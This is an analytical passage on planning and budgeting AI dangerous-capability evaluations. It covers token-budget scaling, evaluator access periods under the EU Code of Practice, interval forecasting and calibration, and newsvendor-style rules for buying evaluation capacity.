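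A spending limit can affect a model's score. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 problems posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to write a proof or disproof that a program can check. It gets one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved two, for $218 and $247, and four other models solved none. Every unsuccessful attempt ran out of budget, so testing Astra cost roughly $20,000, close to the maximum of 68 × $300.

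Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the scaffold, and the model solved three more problems. The successful attempts cost $363 and $617 for two of the problems, and $405 and $1,384 for the third, which Astra solved twice. The $300 limit would have cut off all four. Epoch spent over $220,000 across all its attempts, about 11 times the cost of the benchmark run, to get five solved problems instead of two. An evaluation team cannot know beforehand whether such spending will uncover anything. Epoch paid for between two and five attempts on most of the problems that remained unsolved.

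Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them through a single release of proofs by OpenAI. These solutions may end up in the training data of later models, and evaluators would then have to leave those problems out. A quarter of the test had become vulnerable to this within three months. The invented developer should not assume it will pay for tasks and baselines only once.

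### How a small token budget understates ability

Evaluators usually cap the tokens a model can use on each attempt, which keeps the bill predictable. If the model reaches the cap while still making progress, the evaluators record a failure on a task it would have completed with a larger budget.

For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute and the security company Irregular gave models unusually large budgets on some of their private cyber tests. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. Its success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled:

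success rate at *T* tokens ≈ *s* + *b* · log₂(*T*/*T*₀)

where *s* is the success rate at a starting budget *T*₀ and *b* is the gain from each doubling. About 8 per cent of the tasks yielded only when AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The gains were larger for models released in November 2025 than for older ones.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent of the time with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points each time the tokens double. If the pattern continued, reaching 50 per cent would take about 650 million tokens, 13 times as many as reaching 30 per cent. So a team can keep finding more ability by spending more on tokens, but each further percentage point costs more than the last.

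Individual attempts were still affordable at the 50-million-token limit, costing about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. The expense comes from running many tasks several times. To choose a limit, AISI suggests looking at the cost per success, which is the money spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget is too small for most tasks, falls as more attempts succeed, and rises again when the extra tokens go mainly to attempts that fail anyway. Setting the limit near the lowest point would be a sensible way to estimate what an attack costs an efficient criminal, but it would miss what a well-funded attacker could achieve by spending more.

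Planners who extrapolate from tests with small token budgets can also underestimate both what models can do now and how fast they are improving. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' 80 per cent time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is rough, since AISI's earlier analysis of its cyber suite had no task longer than 12 hours. For models released over the past year, the trend was also about 60 per cent steeper with the larger budget, which would shorten a 4-month doubling time to 2.5 months.

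Extra tokens help more on some tests than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five tests outside cybersecurity, comparing the token budgets that evaluators usually allow with much larger ones. Each model made five attempts per task in each condition.

| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in points |
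|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The figures for the two software tests are low partly because their usual budgets were already large. On HealthBench, by contrast, scores levelled off within a budget of 16,000 tokens.

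McFadyen and colleagues also let models submit up to 999 answers, and counted an attempt as successful if any of them was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was correct, and 9 when it did not. This scoring makes sense for hacking, because an attacker can tell whether a break-in has worked, but less sense for medical advice, because a patient can't tell which of several answers is right. How generous the rules should be therefore depends on the danger the team is trying to measure.

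A team can save money by running a few tasks at a very large budget, seeing where the success rate levels off, and using that point to set the limit for the rest. AISI is developing a "minimum informative budget" along these lines. *EarlyEval* instead predicts from the early steps whether an attempt will succeed, and stops the attempt once confidence in the prediction is high enough. In tests on three agent benchmarks, this largely preserved the scores and rankings. Stopping early is riskier in tests for dangerous abilities, because a success that comes only after 40 million tokens may look like a failure for most of the run.

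### Why cheaper tokens may not lower the total

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run models on three tests of science, mathematics and software engineering between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest price then available. The cost of reaching a given score fell about 5- to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running the best-scoring model at the time rose 3- to 18-fold a year.

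The price of a given level of performance can fall while the cost of running the newest models rises, because better models are often larger and reason at greater length. If the price of a token falls to a tenth but a small improvement in the score takes 100 times as many tokens, the bill rises tenfold. A company that wants last year's performance can pay less for it, but an evaluation team has to test the newest model, so its costs are more likely to rise.

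The evidence is stronger for the fall than for the rise. The rising trend is based on only five to seven record-setting models per test. Gundlach and colleagues found that the average cost of a benchmark run, across all models, had stayed level or increased. The software test had so little data that even the fall is uncertain there. Gundlach and colleagues also excluded the newest agent tests, which they expect to be more expensive.

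Cheaper tokens also help attackers. Suppose a team wants to test what a criminal could do with $1,000. If token prices halve, the criminal can buy twice as many, so the test must use twice as many and costs the same as before.

The team should record tokens as well as dollars, because prices change. Kapoor's team notes that the price of OpenAI's o3 model had fallen by 80 per cent since its release, so a planner who had kept only the old bills would overestimate the cost of repeating the evaluation. A developer testing its own model doesn't pay the public price, but it can't use those chips for other work during the test. When all its chips are busy, the public price is a fair first estimate of the revenue it gives up.

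### When cost does not follow task length

The formula's main simplification is that inference costs rise in proportion to the time a person would need. AISI tested this by comparing human time with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each of 289 software and cyber tasks. The relationship followed a power law:

tokens = *k* · *L*^β

with β between roughly 0.7 and 1.0. If β is 1, cost is proportional to length, as the formula assumes. If β is 0.7, a 16-hour task needs only about 7 times as many tokens as a one-hour task, and the invented developer would pay $70 per attempt instead of $160.

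But AISI also gives round figures that imply token use rises much faster than task length. It puts an hour-long task at millions of tokens and a week's work at billions, which is about a thousandfold increase for a task 40 times as long. An exponent of 1 or less would give at most a 40-fold increase. AISI describes the underlying analysis as forthcoming, and until it appears a planner should allow for costs that rise more slowly than task length or much faster.

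The invented figure of $10 per human hour is at least plausible. If a $60 attempt used 50 million tokens, the price would be $1.20 per million. AISI found that models needed at least 30 million tokens to complete The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack that would take an expert about 20 hours. At that price, 30 million tokens would cost $36, or less than $2 per human hour. A billion tokens for a 40-hour week would cost $1,200, or $30 per human hour.

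Human difficulty ratings can be a poor guide to how many tokens an agent will use on a single task. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared experts' difficulty ratings with token use on 500 software tasks and found only a weak relationship. In the most expensive runs, agents repeatedly viewed and changed the same files. Only three of the tasks were rated above four hours, so the result is weak evidence about long tasks. A budget for 60 tasks can tolerate errors on individual tasks, which partly cancel out, but not a wrong exponent, which skews the estimate for every long task in the same direction.

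*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found that token use mostly rose less than proportionally with the time strong human solvers needed, but it analysed only problems that a model solved at least half the time. An evaluation team also has to pay for failed attempts, and an attempt at a problem beyond the model's ability may continue until it reaches the spending limit. In the Erdős benchmark run, 66 of Astra's 68 attempts reached that limit.

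For very hard tasks, the spending limit per attempt is therefore a better guide to cost than task length. The team sets the limit, so it can calculate the maximum bill exactly. With a $300 limit, the hypothetical developer's 480 attempts would cost at most $144,000 per model, however long the tasks were. The team would have to accept that some recorded failures might only be attempts that reached the limit.

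### Calendar time and outside evaluators

A shortage of chips can delay testing even when the developer has enough money. If each attempt at a 16-hour task took the model four hours, the developer's 480 attempts would take 80 days if run one after another, or one day if run 80 at a time. Kapoor and colleagues cut their testing from weeks to hours by using hundreds of virtual machines in parallel. A developer can do the same only if it can free enough chips for a short period, and a yearly average of chip use would not show this peak.

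The EU Code affects both the size of the tests and the time allowed for them. Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and to match the abilities of people who might misuse the model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Its examples include adjusting the test's compute, scaffold and tools. A signatory would therefore find it hard to defend a token limit far below what a serious attacker could afford. However, the Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), leaves room for cheaper methods by allowing a less advanced one if it can conclusively rule out the risk.

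Signatories must also arrange for independent outside evaluators. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists two exemptions, one for a model "similarly safe" to a model that already complies with the Code and one for a company that cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exemption gives companies a reason to document their search, and it could leave a model without an outside test if evaluators are scarce.

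Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. They also read it as calling for adequate staffing. Evaluators have often had much less time. Outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4, and Apollo Research and AISI had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is about a quarter of the time the Code recommends. These are two models from one company in 2025, so they don't establish an industry average.

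With three weeks or less, evaluators usually lack time to design new methods, adapt existing ones, build a scaffold for the particular model, or rerun tests that failed. They can still run existing tests and find the more obvious dangers. A pass after one week is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a pass after four, even if the scores are the same.

Companies have reasons to keep the access period short. Charnock and colleagues note that longer access takes up the company's staff and may delay a release. The model may also change during the 20 days, in which case evaluators will have tested a version that customers never use. Richer access can save some time because, for instance, evaluators who can see the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers need fewer samples to estimate how well it performs. But more kinds of access usually also create more work for evaluators, so a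 company can't simply offer richer access instead of more time.

If all six of the hypothetical developer's models need the full 20 business days, outside evaluation will take 120 business days a year, nearly half the working year. One team could evaluate all six only if they were ready at least 20 business days apart. If two models are ready in the same month, the developer needs a second team or has to delay one of them. Before each evaluation can begin, the developer and evaluators have to agree terms, sign confidentiality agreements and set up secure access, so the developer must book its evaluators before it knows exactly when each model will be ready.

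## Building a range and checking its accuracy

The cost of the invented developer's evaluations depends mainly on the length of the test tasks, which has to increase as the models' time horizon grows. Doubling the length of the tasks would double the cost, while testing twelve models a year instead of six would raise it by about half. A range for next year's evaluation budget should therefore start from the time horizon.

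### From growth rates to a bill

A planner who doesn't know which fitted trend is right has to calculate next year's bill using several, because the statistical interval for one trend only covers the error in fitting one curve to one set of models. Suppose the developer's best model has a time horizon of 16 hours today. METR's interval for models since 2023, a doubling of the time horizon every 107 to 161 days, would put next year's bill between $4.3 million and $9.5 million. That interval excludes METR's estimates from other starting years, which are 89 and 196 days.

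The developer chooses three of the measured growth rates: 196 days, 122 days (the four months on which later estimates have settled) and 89 days. The first replaces the staff's rough guess of 7 months. If the horizon doubles every *d* days, its length in a year is

*L* = 16 × 2^(365/*d*)

and the yearly bill, at the invented prices, is $55,800 × *L*.

| Doubling time | Time horizon after a year | Yearly cost | Human hours for baselines |
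|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 58 hours | $3.2 million | 10,500 |
| 122 days | 127 hours | $7.1 million | 22,900 |
| 89 days | 275 hours | $15.3 million | 49,400 |

Today's bill, with 16-hour tasks, is $0.9 million. The highest figure, $15.3 million, is useful mainly as a warning that the present method may not last. It assumes that the developer keeps working in the same way, but the baselines alone would occupy about 24 people full-time for a year, and each attempt would take nearly seven weeks. Long before that, the team would probably use fewer tasks or estimate their length without timing anyone.

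The formula that turns hours into dollars is also uncertain. AISI's lowest estimate was that token use rises with task length to the power of 0.7. If the developer's inference costs followed that pattern, the lowest bill would fall to $2.1 million and the highest would fall from $15.3 million to about $8.9 million, nearly all of which would pay for baselines. If costs rose more steeply with task length than the formula assumes, both bills would be higher.

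Then there is the error in today's measurement. The true horizon may be 2.3 times longer or shorter than 16 hours, if the human completion times are as uncertain as ErnestScribbler's reanalysis allowed. Applying the factor to both ends of the original range gives $1.4 million to $35 million. That is too pessimistic as a summary, because it assumes that the worst measurement error always coincides with the worst growth rate. If the two errors are independent and roughly equally likely to be this large, the planner can combine them by converting each to a logarithm, squaring, adding and taking the square root. For the upper end, the growth rate contributes a factor of 2.16 above the middle case and the measurement a factor of 2.3:

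√((ln 2.16)² + (ln 2.3)²) ≈ 1.13

A logarithm of 1.13 corresponds to a factor of about 3.1, so the upper end is $22 million. The same calculation puts the lower end at $2.3 million.

Finally, the planner writes down what the range leaves out. This range omits everything the cost formula left out, including task writing and outside evaluators, and any kind of capability that needs a new test. It assumes six models and constant prices. It also leaves out the 2.5-month doubling time implied by AISI's tests with larger token budgets. At that pace, the middle estimate of the starting point alone would lead to a bill of about $25 million.

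### What a range allows a planner to conclude

People use the word "range" for three different things. One is a *probability interval*, which has a stated chance of containing the true value. If the developer's finance department trusts a 90 per cent interval of $3 million to $16 million, with equal chances of a miss on either side, it can conclude that a budget of $16 million has about a 5 per cent chance of being too small. It can also combine that chance with others, such as the chance that a new investor arrives before the money runs out.

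A *set of scenarios* has no such probabilities. The bills of $3.2 million, $7.1 million and $15.3 million are an example. The developer can use them to work out what it would do in each case, and might find, for example, that it couldn't hire enough people for the third. The middle bill isn't necessarily the most likely, and the actual bill could be lower or higher than all three.

A *pair of bounds* is a minimum and a maximum that the quantity cannot pass. Few forecasts of AI capability have such bounds, but a company can create them through its own rules. For example, with the $300 limit on each attempt, $864,000 will cover a year's inference for all six models, however capable they turn out to be.

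Confusing scenarios, bounds and probability intervals leads to bad purchases. A manager who reads the scenarios as bounds will think $15.3 million is enough whatever happens, and one who treats them as a probability interval will trust a risk figure that nobody has estimated.

### Averages and midpoints

Finance departments often ask for one number even after they have received a range. Suppose the planner gives the three growth rates equal weight, purely to see what an average would look like. The answer depends on what the planner averages:

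- The average of the three doubling times is 136 days, which leads to a bill of $5.8 million.
- The average number of doublings in a year is 2.99, which leads to $7.1 million.
- The average of the three bills is $8.6 million.

The figures differ because growth compounds. Starting from a bill of $7.1 million, one more doubling adds $7.1 million, while one fewer saves only about $3.6 million. By Jensen's inequality, if *g* is the uncertain number of doublings, the average of 2^*g* is never less than 2 raised to the average of *g*. A planner who wants to know average spending therefore needs to calculate the bill for each growth rate and then average the bills. Averaging the growth rates first gives a figure closer to a middle case, which is lower than average spending.

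The midpoint of the range is not a safe default either. Halfway between $3.2 million and $15.3 million is $9.3 million, which is about $6 million too much in the slow case and $6 million too little in the fast one, and these errors have different consequences. In the slow case, the developer can use the extra $6 million elsewhere, unless it has already committed the money to chips. In the fast case, the models have a horizon of 275 hours, and the developer can afford either 36 of its 60 tasks or all 60 at no more than 166 hours each. The shorter tasks would be too easy for those models.

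### Scoring a range

Once the outcome is known, anyone can check whether it fell inside the stated range. *Coverage* is the share of outcomes that fall inside their stated ranges. If a forecaster's 90 per cent ranges are accurate, coverage should be close to 90 per cent over many forecasts.

Yearly budgets provide too few cases to check whether a forecaster's ranges are accurate. Collecting ten takes a decade, and even a forecaster whose ranges each have a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value will get seven or fewer right out of ten about 7 per cent of the time. The developer can learn faster by also forecasting things it will soon observe, such as the horizon of its next model, the cost of each test run and the time each baseline takes. However, forecasts made in the same month tend to be wrong together, so twenty of them provide less information than twenty independent ones.

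Coverage also takes no account of width. A forecaster could reach exactly 90 per cent by giving an absurdly wide range nine times out of ten and an absurdly narrow one the tenth time. Gneiting and Raftery (2007), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe an *interval score* that counts both width and misses. For a range from *l* to *u* with a stated probability of 1 − α, and an actual outcome *x*, the score is

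- (*u* − *l*) if *x* falls inside the range;
- (*u* − *l*) + (2/α) · (*l* − *x*) if *x* falls below it;
- (*u* − *l*) + (2/α) · (*x* − *u*) if *x* falls above it.

Lower scores are better. For a 90 per cent range, α is 0.1, so 2/α is 20. Each million dollars of width adds one point to the score, and each million dollars by which the actual figure falls outside the range adds 20.

Imagine that two of the developer's staff give 90 per cent ranges for next year's bill. One says $6 million to $9 million and the other says $3 million to $16 million.

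| Actual bill | Score for $6–9 million | Score for $3–16 million |
|---|---|---|
| $3.2 million | 3 + 20 × 2.8 = 59 | 13 |
| $7.1 million | 3 | 13 |
| $9.5 million | 3 + 20 × 0.5 = 13 | 13 |
| $15.3 million | 3 + 20 × 6.3 = 129 | 13 |

The narrow range scores better if the bill is close to it and much worse otherwise. Over many forecasts, narrow ranges can score better even if they miss too often. If the first forecaster missed once in five forecasts, by $1 million each time, the average score would be 3 + 20 × 0.2 × 1 = 7. The second forecaster would score 13 despite never missing. The first forecaster is overconfident, with coverage of 80 per cent, but the misses are small and the ranges are far more useful for planning.

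The multiplier of 20 gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Raising the upper end by $1 adds $1 to the width, but cuts the penalty by $20 if the bill turns out to be higher still. That is worthwhile as long as the forecaster believes there is more than a 1 in 20 chance of a higher bill. The same reasoning applies at the lower end, so forecasters do best by leaving a 5 per cent chance on each side, which is the definition of a central 90 per cent range.

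Because these quantities grow so fast, the planner may want to score their logarithms instead of the dollar amounts. Otherwise, a miss in a year with a $15 million bill will outweigh several misses of the same percentage in years with a $1 million bill.

### How narrow people's ranges are

In many experiments, people's 90 per cent ranges have typically contained the truth only about half the time. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, tested whether expertise helps. They asked University of California, San Diego, students and information technology professionals for ranges on questions about the university and the technology industry, so that each group was expert on only one subject. Experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower, so experts and novices were about equally overconfident. An AI developer can therefore expect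 its engineers to give better central estimates than its accountants, but their ranges to miss the truth about as often.

Forecasts by chief financial officers are closer to budget forecasting. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) analysed more than 13,300 forecasts of stock-market returns that senior American finance executives had made over a decade. The executives gave a low figure that they thought the actual return had a 1 in 10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a 1 in 10 chance of exceeding. These 80 per cent ranges contained the actual return only 36 per cent of the time. If executives' budget ranges were equally overconfident, the actual figure would fall outside them in nearly two years out of three. A calibrated forecaster would have given wider ranges to allow for how hard stock returns are to predict.

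Soll and Klayman (2004) found in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* that the ranges were sometimes only 40 per cent as wide as they needed to be. In that case, the forecaster who gave $6 million to $9 million would have needed a range $7.5 million wide. Widening every range by a fixed factor would be a crude correction, because overconfidence varied greatly with the subject and with how the researchers asked the question.

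Training makes people's ranges more accurate but still leaves them too narrow. Alpert and Raiffa, in *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors* (1982), asked students at Harvard Business School for 98 per cent ranges on quantities such as American egg production. The truth should have fallen outside 2 per cent of the ranges, but it fell outside 34 per cent. After seeing how badly they had done, the students answered a second set of questions, and the truth fell outside 19 per cent of their ranges, still nearly ten times the intended rate.

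Changing how the question is asked may help more. In *When 90% Confidence Intervals Are 50% Certain*, Teigen and Jørgensen (2005) found that people who had just given a 90 per cent range often thought it had only an even chance of containing the answer. They seemed to choose a reasonable-looking range while paying little attention to the percentage. People gave wider ranges when asked separately for a value that the truth would probably exceed and one that it would probably not exceed.

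Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A Simple Remedy for Overprecision in Judgment*, divided the possible answers into bins and asked people to assign a probability to each. In one experiment, people predicted a future temperature. Ordinary 90 per cent ranges contained the actual temperature about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 74 per cent for ranges calculated from the bin probabilities. The developer could do the same by asking its staff how likely the bill is to be below $2 million, between $2 million and $4 million, and so on up to "more than $30 million". Staff who had never considered a bill of $25 million would then have to assign a probability, possibly zero, to the bin that contains it.

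Combining several people's ranges also helps. Simple averaging centres the range better, because people's errors partly cancel, but the combined range is only as wide as the average one. Park and Budescu (2015), in *Aggregating Multiple Probability Intervals to Improve Calibration*, compared several ways of combining ranges, using data from earlier experiments. All of them reduced overconfidence to some degree, but taking the lower quartile of people's low figures and the upper quartile of their high figures gave the best balance between accuracy and width.

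Suppose five of the invented developer's staff give low figures of $3, 4, 5, 5 and 6 million and high figures of $8, 9, 10, 13 and 16 million. Averaging gives a range of $4.6 million to $11.2 million, and the quartile method gives $4 million to $13 million. Taking the lowest and highest figures gives $3 million to $16 million, but one very cautious colleague could set the whole range. None of these methods can correct an error that all five share, for instance because they all read the same chart.

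Most of these experiments used questions whose answers people could look up, so their results may not carry over exactly to forecasts of AI. But it would be unwise to assume that people who forecast AI do better, because few of them have a long enough record of scored ranges to show it.

### Date ranges under the EU Code

Companies that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* commit to making a related forecast. Under Measure 1.1 of its safety chapter, written by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, a company divides each serious risk into tiers and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution. The company must justify it and state the assumptions and uncertainties behind it.

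METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for a hypothetical developer, shows what an entry might look like. It has blanks for the probability of passing the current highest tier within a chosen number of months, and for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the date this happens. One of its example tiers for cyberattacks begins when a model succeeds half the time on problems that take a typical human expert eight hours.

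The hypothetical developer could fill in such an entry with the growth rates it used for its budget. Suppose its next tier begins at a time horizon of 160 hours, about a working month. Growing from today's estimated 16 hours to 160 takes 3.3 doublings, or about 10 months at the fastest of the three rates, 13 at the middle one and 21 at the slowest. If today's horizon could also be 2.3 times longer or shorter than estimated, the range widens to between 6 and 29 months.

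The company can't write 10, 13 and 21 months in the template's three blanks, because the blanks are for percentiles and the three dates are scenarios. Someone has to judge how likely each growth rate is, and the Code requires justifications, so the company should record who made that judgment and why. The entries must also agree with one another. For example, if the 50th percentile is 13 months, the probability of passing the tier within 12 months has to be below one half.

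The public has little to check such forecasts against. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines the capability levels at which its models could pose severe risks, but its sections on those levels and on risk assessment give no dates for reaching them. Google also sets "alert thresholds" to warn it that a model may reach one of these levels before the next assessment. Setting these thresholds requires some estimate of how far a model could advance between assessments, so Google probably has estimates that it doesn't publish. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, announced in May 2026, is only the public summary of the framework that the company maintains under the Code.

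The Code (Samwald et al.) requires signatories to give the Commission's AI Office unredacted access to their frameworks, and to each update, within five business days of confirming them. A company must reassess its framework at least every 12 months once its model is on the market, and each update must include a dated list of what changed and why. The AI Office could therefore compare old estimates with what happened. Without the earlier versions, it could not show that a company that revised its dates every year had missed any. A missed date is not in itself a breach, because the Code treats information about future developments as subject to change.

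Companies may also base their estimates on surveys, combined forecasts and other joint work with other providers. Pooling would let each company benefit from evidence that its rivals keep private. However, a forecast of when a dangerous ability will arrive may also reveal when a product will be released. A neutral organisation could reduce that problem by collecting the forecasts and returning only the combined range. But it could not remove errors that the companies share, and companies that rely on the same METR chart will share many.

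The Signatory Taskforce, in which the signatories meet the AI Office, discussed pooled forecasts in March 2026. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), a summary of the 17 July meeting, mentions no decision on them. That meeting covered monitoring models after release, copyright, and clauses that let a company go further because a competitor has released something unsafe. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026) also describes the monitoring and copyright rules in detail, and reports that the AI Office published its own account on 3 August.

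### Does a wide range excuse any outcome?

A manager who forecasts a bill of between $3 million and $16 million will seldom be wrong, and colleagues may reasonably suspect that the manager chose such a wide range for that reason. A company could likewise comply with the wording of the Code by giving an uninformative forecast, such as that it will reach the next tier in "six months to ten years".

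The interval score removes much of the incentive to do this, because it penalizes width in every forecast. A range of zero to $1 billion would always contain the bill and score 1,000. But the score only works when people forecast repeatedly and someone compares the results. For a single large purchase, colleagues have to examine the reasons for the width instead. In this example, they can trace the lower and upper ends to particular doubling times and to a particular error in measuring today's models. If the range had been $3 million to $16 million because the manager felt unsure, they would have no such assumptions to examine.

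Separating the two sources of error also shows how the developer could narrow the range. With both, the bill runs from $2.3 million to $22 million. If the developer could measure today's horizon perfectly, the range would shrink to $3.2–15.3 million. Perfect knowledge of the growth rate would shrink it by about the same amount, to $3.1–16.3 million. Nobody can buy perfect knowledge of the growth rate this year, but the developer can pay more people to attempt its tasks and start getting better measurements of the horizon within weeks.

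## Deciding how much capacity to commit to

The hypothetical developer expects next year's evaluations to cost between $3.2 million and $15.3 million. If it has to book all its testers and chips for the year now, how much it should book depends on how bad a shortage would be compared with a surplus.

In this invented example, a unit is $1 million of capacity, *o* is the cost of each excess unit and *u* is the cost of each missing one. If the developer can't resell or reuse an excess unit, it loses the whole price, so *o* is $1 million. Each missing unit delays a release by two weeks, and each week of delay costs $2 million in profit. The developer loses $4 million but saves the unit's $1 million price, so *u* is $3 million.

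### Buying when the probabilities are trustworthy

Operations researchers call this the *newsvendor problem*, after a newspaper seller who has to buy the day's copies before knowing how many people will want one. Imagine that the developer has settled on *q* units and is considering one more. The extra unit saves *u* if the need turns out to be greater than *q*, and wastes *o* otherwise. If *F*(*q*) is the probability that the need is no greater than *q*, the extra unit is worth buying as long as

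*u* · (1 − *F*(*q*)) > *o* · *F*(*q*)

The developer should therefore stop at the amount where

*F*(*q*) = *u* / (*u* + *o*)

With *u* at 3 and *o* at 1, the ratio is 0.75, so the developer minimises its average cost by buying enough to have a 75 per cent chance of meeting its need.

If there are only a few possible needs, the buyer chooses the smallest one at which the cumulative probability reaches the ratio, as Andersson, Jörnsten and colleagues (2013) explain in *A maximum entropy approach to the newsvendor problem with partial information*. The developer's three growth rates led to bills of $3.2 million, $7.1 million and $15.3 million. If the fastest growth has a 24 per cent chance, the two lower bills together have a 76 per cent chance, and the developer should buy $7.1 million of capacity. If the fastest growth has a 26 per cent chance, it should buy $15.3 million. Two colleagues with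 these estimates, which are two percentage points apart, would recommend purchases that differ by $8.2 million. Near 25 per cent, the average costs of the two purchases are within about $0.3 million of each other, so neither colleague is making a large mistake on average, but the larger purchase commits more than twice as much of the company's cash.

### Buying with only a range

Without probabilities, the developer can't calculate an average cost, but it can still limit its *regret*, which is how much worse a purchase turns out than the best purchase for the need that actually arises. If the need is at the lower bound *L*, the developer regrets the excess, *o* · (*q* − *L*). If the need is at the upper bound *H*, it regrets the shortage, *u* · (*H* − *q*). Anything in between causes less regret than one of these two. Buying more increases the first and reduces the second, so the largest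 possible regret is smallest when they are equal:

*o* · (*q* − *L*) = *u* · (*H* − *q*), which gives *q* = (*oL* + *uH*) / (*u* + *o*)

For the invented developer, *q* = (3.2 + 3 × 15.3) / 4, or about $12.3 million. This limits its regret to $9.1 million, whichever end of the range turns out to be right. Buying at the midpoint of $9.25 million could leave it with a regret of up to $18.2 million.

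*Robust Newsvendor Competition* (Jiang, Netessine and Savin, 2007) gives the same weighted average for a seller who knows only the lowest and highest possible demand, and credits it to the operations researcher Vairaktarakis. *Regret in the Newsvendor Model with Partial Information* (Perakis and Roels, 2008) compares an order with the best one for an unknown probability distribution, rather than the best one for a single outcome. Jiang and colleagues prove that both comparisons lead to the same order when the seller knows only the range of demand.

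The formula also gives the same answer as the newsvendor rule with a uniform distribution, where every bill between *L* and *H* is equally likely. *F*(*q*) is then (*q* − *L*) / (*H* − *L*), and setting it equal to *u* / (*u* + *o*) gives the same *q*. So a manager who uses the formula to avoid stating probabilities will spend as much as one who thinks all bills in the range are equally likely. That belief is questionable here, because the bill grows by doubling. If every number of doublings within the range were equally likely, the newsvendor rule would give $10.3 million.

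The purchase also depends on the ratio of *u* to *o*.

| Cost of a missing unit, if an excess unit costs $1 million | Share of the way from *L* to *H* | Purchase | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.33 million | 25% | $6.2 million | $3.0 million |
| $1 million | 50% | $9.25 million | $6.1 million |
| $3 million | 75% | $12.3 million | $9.1 million |
| $9 million | 90% | $14.1 million | $10.9 million |
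| $19 million | 95% | $14.7 million | $11.5 million |

Once shortages are much more expensive than excess, the exact ratio matters less than the upper end of the range. Tripling *u* from 3 to 9 adds $1.8 million to the purchase. Using the wider range of $2.3–22 million, which allows for error in measuring today's models, raises the purchase from $12.3 million to $17.1 million. With *u* at 3, each $1 million added to *H* adds $750,000 to the purchase, so anyone who wants a bigger budget has a reason to propose a more extreme high case. The developer's high case is also only a scenario, so the need could exceed it, and regret could then exceed $9.1 million.

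### Other rules and what they leave out

A rule that sounds more cautious is to choose the purchase with the highest worst-case profit. Jiang and colleagues show that a seller who follows it orders only enough to meet the lower bound of demand, because profit is always lowest when demand is lowest and missed sales don't count as losses. The invented developer would buy $3.2 million of capacity, and its regret at the high end of demand would be $36.3 million. A company whose accounts record idle chips but not skipped tests may follow this rule without having chosen it. Chen and Xie (2020), in *Regret in the Newsvendor Model with Demand and Yield Randomness*, describe minimising regret as a way to avoid both this extreme and the opposite one of considering only the best case.

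In 1958 the mathematician Herbert Scarf found the best worst-case order for a buyer who knows the mean μ and standard deviation σ of demand but not the shape of its distribution:

*q* = μ + (σ/2) · (√(*u*/*o*) − √(*o*/*u*))

The buyer orders more than the mean if shortages cost more than excess, and less than the mean if shortages cost less. If the developer's three bills get equal weight, which is an arbitrary choice, their standard deviation is about $5.0 million. The rule then gives an order of a little under $11.5 million, about $2.9 million above their mean. *Robust knapsack ordering for a partially-informed newsvendor with budget constraint* (2023) extends this kind of analysis to several items that share one budget, which is closer to the position of a team dividing its money between chips, testers and outside evaluators.

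Andersson and colleagues object that Scarf's rule protects against worst cases that may be very unlikely. Taken to its extreme, this reasoning would lead a shop in California to order nothing, in case of a catastrophic earthquake. Andersson and colleagues tested Scarf's rule, minimax regret and a third method on many random demand distributions. The third method, which picks the distribution that assumes least beyond the known mean and variance, did considerably better on average, and in most cases it also protected better against bad results. However, they acknowledge that the outcome depends on how the random distributions are generated, and nobody knows the right way to generate them for AI. *The price of information* (2006) found that knowing the shape of demand is generally worth more than knowing its mean and variance. If so, the developer would learn more from its staff's bin probabilities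 than from an average.

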